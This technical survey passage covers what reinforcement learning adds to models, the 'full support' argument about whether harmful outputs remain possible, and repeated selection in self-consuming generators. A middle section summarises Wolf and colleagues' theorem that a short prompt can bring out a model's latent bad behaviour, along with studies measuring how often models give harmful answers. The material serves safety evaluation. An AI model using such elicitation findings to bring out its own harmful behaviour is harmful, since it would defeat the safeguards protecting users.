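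A limit on response length can make an existing ability look new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from. When responses were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in first-try accuracy came from changes in how often the model finished within the limit. With more tokens, the original models closed most of that gap.

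Yang also measured how much the trained models scored on problems that the original model got wrong in all eight of its finished tries, then subtracted how much the original scored on problems that the trained models got wrong in all of theirs. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since they are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by resampling or reading the responses, and 3.5% of these apparent gains held up.

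*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found a clearer gain in image generators. People checked images from a model before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 128 tries for each of 398 prompts. The trained model succeeded on 20 prompts where the original failed, and the reverse was true for 3. With 1,024 tries, the original succeeded on 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 prompts combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. People checked only images that automatic judges had passed, so the original may have succeeded on more.

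Whether reinforcement learning helps a model solve problems it previously couldn't, even with many tries, seems to depend on what the model learned earlier. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds gains at 128 tries only if earlier training covered the task lightly and the new problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised its success on school mathematics problems both on the first try and within 32 tries. These results are consistent with the weak gains on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where the original models could already solve most questions given enough tries.

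A model can learn from worked solutions without having to sample them first. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics data in two ways, by imitating solutions and by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate on the first try, at 41% against 36%. Within 256 tries, however, the model trained by imitation solved 67% of the questions, the original model 63%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than the model it started from, at every number of tries they tested.

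Partial credit can help reinforcement learning find unusually good solutions in larger models. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time, for 50 steps of 512 attempts each. The rewards were continuous, so the model could learn from attempts that were still far from a record. When it wrote programs for a graphics chip, for example, faster programs got higher rewards. Its best program took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method also set new records in mathematics, algorithm design and biology. Training wasn't the only cause of these results, because new attempts could start from the best earlier solutions.

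Mehta and Chen's 120-billion-parameter model also improved, on all twelve of their main benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 10.4% to 24.2% on questions about PDF documents, and from 14.8% to 27.5% on office automation tasks. But Mehta and Chen gave each model at most ten attempts at a task in these tests, so we don't know how many of the newly solved tasks the original model would have solved with thousands of attempts.

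## Arguments that rest on every response keeping some probability

If a trained policy never gives any response a probability of exactly zero, it may seem to follow that preference training can suppress bad behaviour but never remove it. In steps, the argument is:

1. After training, the policy gives every response a probability above zero.
2. Some of those responses are harmful.
3. So the policy can still produce harmful responses.
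4. Whatever the policy can produce will appear sooner or later, because somebody finds a prompt that brings it out or because enough people use the model.

This argument relies on the policy giving every response a nonzero probability. Step 1 is true of an ordinary language model that samples from its full vocabulary, however it was trained, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, the policy can still produce a page of random punctuation.

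Step 3 also doesn't limit how rare the harmful responses become. In the gift example, the best policy at β = 0.1 could still suggest "brick", but with a probability of about 6 × 10^−47. Step 4 covers whether anyone ever sees such a response, and it needs more than full support.

### Behaviour that a prompt can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if a behaviour keeps positive weight in a model, then under certain conditions some prompt can bring it out. They describe the model as a mixture of two components, each of which is a probability distribution over texts. The ill-behaved component has weight w and the well-behaved component has weight 1 − w. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved component's average score stays below some negative number after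 any prompt. The theorem states that a prompt of

(1/D) × ( log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's average score to within ε of that negative number, or below it. D is a lower limit on how much the two components' predictions for the next sentence differ, measured by KL divergence.

The required prompt length depends on the weight w only through its logarithm. Making w a million times smaller adds 13.8/D sentences, or fewer than three if D is 5. Choosing the best of n responses adds log(n)/D sentences. Under some further assumptions, if the developer puts fixed instructions before every prompt, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could therefore protect a model in theory.

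Their abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of their framework. But the theorem also requires that the difference between the two components persist however long the text becomes, and that the ill-behaved component keep behaving badly.

Two imaginary models show why this matters. At the start of each text, the first model has a one-in-a-million chance of adopting a hostile character and keeping it to the end. In the second, each sentence has a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile, whatever came before. Both models give every text a positive probability and are equally likely to begin with a hostile sentence. If D is 5 in the first model, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of about four sentences can bring out the hostile character to within 0.1 on the behaviour scale. In the second model, no prompt changes the chance of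 a hostile sentence.

The second model cannot be divided into components that satisfy the theorem's conditions. The whole model gives every text at least w times the probability that a component with weight w gives it, so the KL divergence of the component from the whole model is at most log(1/w), even over a very long text. The component would therefore eventually have to write hostile sentences about as rarely as the whole model does.

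Real language models adapt strongly to their context, so they probably resemble the first model more than the second. Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities in their theorem for Meta's Llama 2 models, using behaviours such as low agreeableness and anti-immigration views. They estimated log(1/w) at between 18 and 30, and D at between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives lengths between about one and seven sentences. But nobody knows how to extract the true components from a model, so in place of the ill-behaved component they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to show the behaviour.

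They also estimated that D was about five times larger in a model trained with RLHF than in one trained only to predict text. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but make the bad behaviour that remains easier to bring out.

### Probability times number of uses

Rare responses can appear when a model is used many times, even if nobody looks for a prompt that produces them. The expected number of occurrences is the probability per use multiplied by the number of uses.

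| Probability per use | Expected in a million uses | Expected in a billion uses | Expected in a trillion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10^−40 | 10^−34 | 10^−31 | 10^−28 |

Full support requires only that every response have a probability above zero, so it does not distinguish rare responses that matter in practice from those that don't. A response with a one-in-a-billion probability matters for a model that people use a billion times. At a billion uses a day, a response with a probability of 10^−40 would take about 3 × 10^28 years to appear, on average.

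The probability per use also depends on the prompt. If the chances of a harmful response to n queries are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A few prompts can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose people use a million prompts equally often. One produces a harmful response 10% of the time, and each of the others does so with a probability of 10^−40. The average probability is then one in 10 million, so a billion uses would produce about 100 harmful responses. A probability of 10^−40 for a typical prompt is reassuring only if no prompt that people use has a much higher probability. If the conditions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem hold, prompts with a much higher probability exist. With D between 5 and 20, lowering the weight of the ill-behaved component from one in a billion to 10^−40 lengthens the prompt that the theorem guarantees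 by only about 4 to 14 sentences.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Ordinary testing misses many rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B picked its most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

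An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many samples even rare mistakes can inflate the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the error rate wasn't that high for every model, but a lower rate could still account for some of the increase.

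Sampling also can't distinguish between extremely small probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the usual estimate is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. They tested other methods on models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, by estimating how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method had only about 65,000 runs.

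The models in that study always output their most likely token. For most prompts, a given rare token therefore had a probability of exactly zero, but a few prompts in a billion still produced it. Always picking the most likely token removes full support, but rare behaviour remains because the prompts still vary.

The methods that worked best used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues apply this to harmful answers by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives them more often. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered copy gives the same harmful answers half the time, in the same proportions. Each harmful answer from the copy counts as 0.0002 of an occurrence, so the average over all its samples is 0.0001, the original model's rate. 500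 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

This method does require the altered copy to give positive probability to every harmful answer that the original could produce, or the estimate will leave some of them out. Mixing some of the original model's token probabilities into the copy's ensures that every such answer has a positive probability. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

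An estimate of zero may mean only that the method failed to find the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling over prompts often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while a method based on the model's internal activations tended to overestimate their probabilities. They propose breaking a rare event into more common steps, such as splitting a one-in-a-billion event into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the one before. Their method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. The activation-based method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

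Researchers can also extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given bad output from a Claude model. They transformed these probabilities, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test forecasts beyond 1,000 times the number of test queries, and they assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries.

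Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a prompt could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long responses. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but it draws artificial prompts from a distribution defined by another language model. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

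### Making rare outputs rarer

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary reinforcement learning can stop making progress on rare bad responses. The algorithm directly lowers the probability of a response only when it samples that response. As bad responses become rarer, training corrects them less often.

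In a small experiment, they trained DistilGPT2 on one prompt and limited its output to two tokens, so that they could calculate the exact total probability of outputs containing any word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but only slightly afterwards. Their method trains a second model to produce low-scoring outputs, then trains the main model to make those outputs less likely. It reached a much lower probability than standard reinforcement learning, with almost the same average reward.

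They also tested models with 135 million and about one billion parameters. The new method gave a better trade-off between average performance and the share of very low-scoring responses, even though it made half as many updates to the main model. They expect it to compare less well when training is far from finished, and they haven't tested it on large models. All these trained models still give every output a positive probability, so neither the standard method nor the new one ever removes bad outputs, although the new one makes them much rarer.

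### Reweighting what the model could already say

Full support also appears in an argument about what training can teach. The optimal policy under a KL penalty gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, so training only reweights what the model could already say. This argument depends on the reference policy's support, and its conclusion holds for the exact optimum. In the gift example, that optimum gives "flowers" zero probability because the reference policy does.

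But this excludes very little if nearly every text is already in the support. Consider a program that picks 100 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,257. It writes gibberish, but it gives every possible 100-token text a probability of about 10^−470, including correct answers to difficult questions. Now take an expert language model that gives every one of those texts a positive probability. If we set each text's score to

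β × log( expert model's probability / random program's probability ),

then the expert model is exactly the best policy, with the random program as its reference policy. Turning gibberish into expert answers therefore counts as reweighting too. Any policy with full support is a reweighting of any other.

The amount of reweighting is more informative. Suppose one response starts with a small probability p and all the others have the same score. For the best policy to give that response half of the probability, it must score about β × log(1/p) higher than the others. At β = 0.1, the required advantage is about 1.4 points for a response that starts at one in a million, and about 108 points for a particular 100-token text from the random program. With a 108-point gap, a Bradley-Terry model would give each of the other responses a probability of about 10^−47 of being preferred to that text, and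 no realistic number of comparisons could establish a gap that large.

Several rounds of training can also change a policy more than one round can. If a developer uses each newly trained policy as the next reference policy, the changes multiply. Ten rounds that each increase a response's odds by a factor of 1,000 increase them by a factor of 10^30 in total. The set of responses with nonzero probability stays the same throughout, but the final model may behave nothing like the first.

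The conclusion that training adds no useful ability depends on a premise about practical support, namely that the trained model succeeds only where the original would have succeeded within a realistic number of samples. Researchers can test this premise, and counts of solved questions before and after training show losses as well as gains, with clear gains on some tasks. Full support can't show whether training added useful ability, because it would also hold if training had turned a random program into an expert.

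### Repeated selection

Image generators such as Midjourney often show a user several pictures for one prompt, and the user picks a favourite. Some of these favourites end up in datasets that developers can use to train later models. It might seem that this process preserves variety:

1. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so every output has a positive chance of beating any other.
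2. Every output that the current model can produce can therefore enter the next training set.
3. So the next model can produce it too, and variety survives however many times the process repeats.

This argument draws a conclusion about the model's own probabilities from the full support of win probabilities. If each new model copies the distribution of chosen outputs exactly, every output keeps a positive probability after any fixed number of rounds, but that probability can shrink towards zero as the rounds continue.

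*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how a model's output distribution changes with each round of retraining. In each round, the current model produces K outputs, a person picks one with Plackett-Luce probabilities, and the next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs. With K = 2, an output's new share is its old share multiplied by twice its average probability of beating a random output from the current model.

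Suppose the model can produce only two outputs, A and B, and initially produces each half the time. A scores 2 points higher than B, so A wins 88% of their comparisons and B wins 12%. In the first round, half the pairs contain one of each, a quarter contain two As and a quarter contain two Bs. A's new share is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.88, or about 69%.

| Round | A's share | B's share | B's share relative to the previous round |
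|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 85% | 15% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.1% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.36% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 99.9997% | 0.0003% | 0.24 |

Once B is rare, nearly every B is paired with an A. If b is B's current share, a fraction of about 2b of the pairs contain a B, and B wins 12% of those, so its next share is about 0.24 × b. B still beats A 12% of the time in every round, and its share stays above zero, but that share approaches zero, so it has no uniform floor across the rounds.

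Showing more candidates makes B disappear faster. With four at a time, as in Midjourney, each round eventually multiplies B's share by about 0.17. This factor approaches exp(−2), or about 0.14, as the number of candidates grows.

An output can lose most of its share even when many people prefer it. In the cat-name example, 40 people in 100 prefer "Ash" to "Smoky". If the model starts by suggesting the names equally often and people choose from two suggestions at a time, the share of "Ash" falls to about 11% after ten rounds. If people choose from a very large number of suggestions at a time, it falls to 1.7%, the same as under the best policy with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues show more generally that, in the limit of many candidates, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same distribution as the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t.

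Repeated selection provably converges to the original distribution restricted to the highest-scoring outputs, provided the original model gives those outputs positive probability. If several outputs tie for the highest score, they keep their original proportions, but even a small score gap eventually eliminates the lower-scoring output. Each round raises the average of exp(score) by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(score), so the process stops only when all the remaining outputs have equal scores.

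Because real training sets are finite, a probability can reach exactly zero much sooner. If each round's training set contains 2,500 chosen outputs, the expected number of Bs in the seventh round of the A and B example is about 0.5, so there is a 60% chance that the set contains none. In that case, a model that copied the training set exactly would never produce B again. A neural network would probably still give B some positive probability, but that training set would not determine how much.

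Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory by repeatedly retraining an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. When they scored pictures by how much each looked like an aeroplane, the generator was producing mostly aeroplanes within ten rounds. They also scored pictures by a classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. This score wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still became more uneven over time.

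### Adding real data

Mixing original data into every training set can prevent this collapse. In the A and B example, suppose half of each training set comes from the original distribution, which is 50% B. B's share then can't fall below 25%, and it settles at about 33%. If only a tenth of each training set is original data, B settles at about 7%. The original data set a minimum for B's share that stays the same in every round, which B's 12% chance of beating A couldn't do.

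Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the original distribution when selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of candidates compared at a time. With four candidates, more than three quarters of the data would have to be original. The worked example shows that variety can survive with much less original data, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee it.

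This protection may not hold when users deliberately choose outputs that harm the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, a later paper from 2025, reports experiments on CIFAR-10 which suggest that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't prevent the damage.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption of fixed tastes with a model in which people gradually come to prefer whatever the generator shows them most. Without real data, a mixture of outputs is stable only if they all have the same score. An output with a large enough early lead takes over, so the starting preferences can determine which output that is. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference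 for cats led the generator towards cats.

When 90% of each training set was real data, the class proportions stayed close to equal from both starting points. With 50% real data and an initial preference for aeroplanes, the four classes tracked in this test had shares between 5.9% and 7.7% after 20 rounds, compared with 10% each in the original data.

Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. But with the experiment's settings, the theorem applies only if selected outputs make up less than one ten-billionth of the training set. The experiment used 10%, so the evidence that 90% real data is enough comes from the experiment, not the theorem. The researchers describe the constants behind the theorem's limit as worst-case values.
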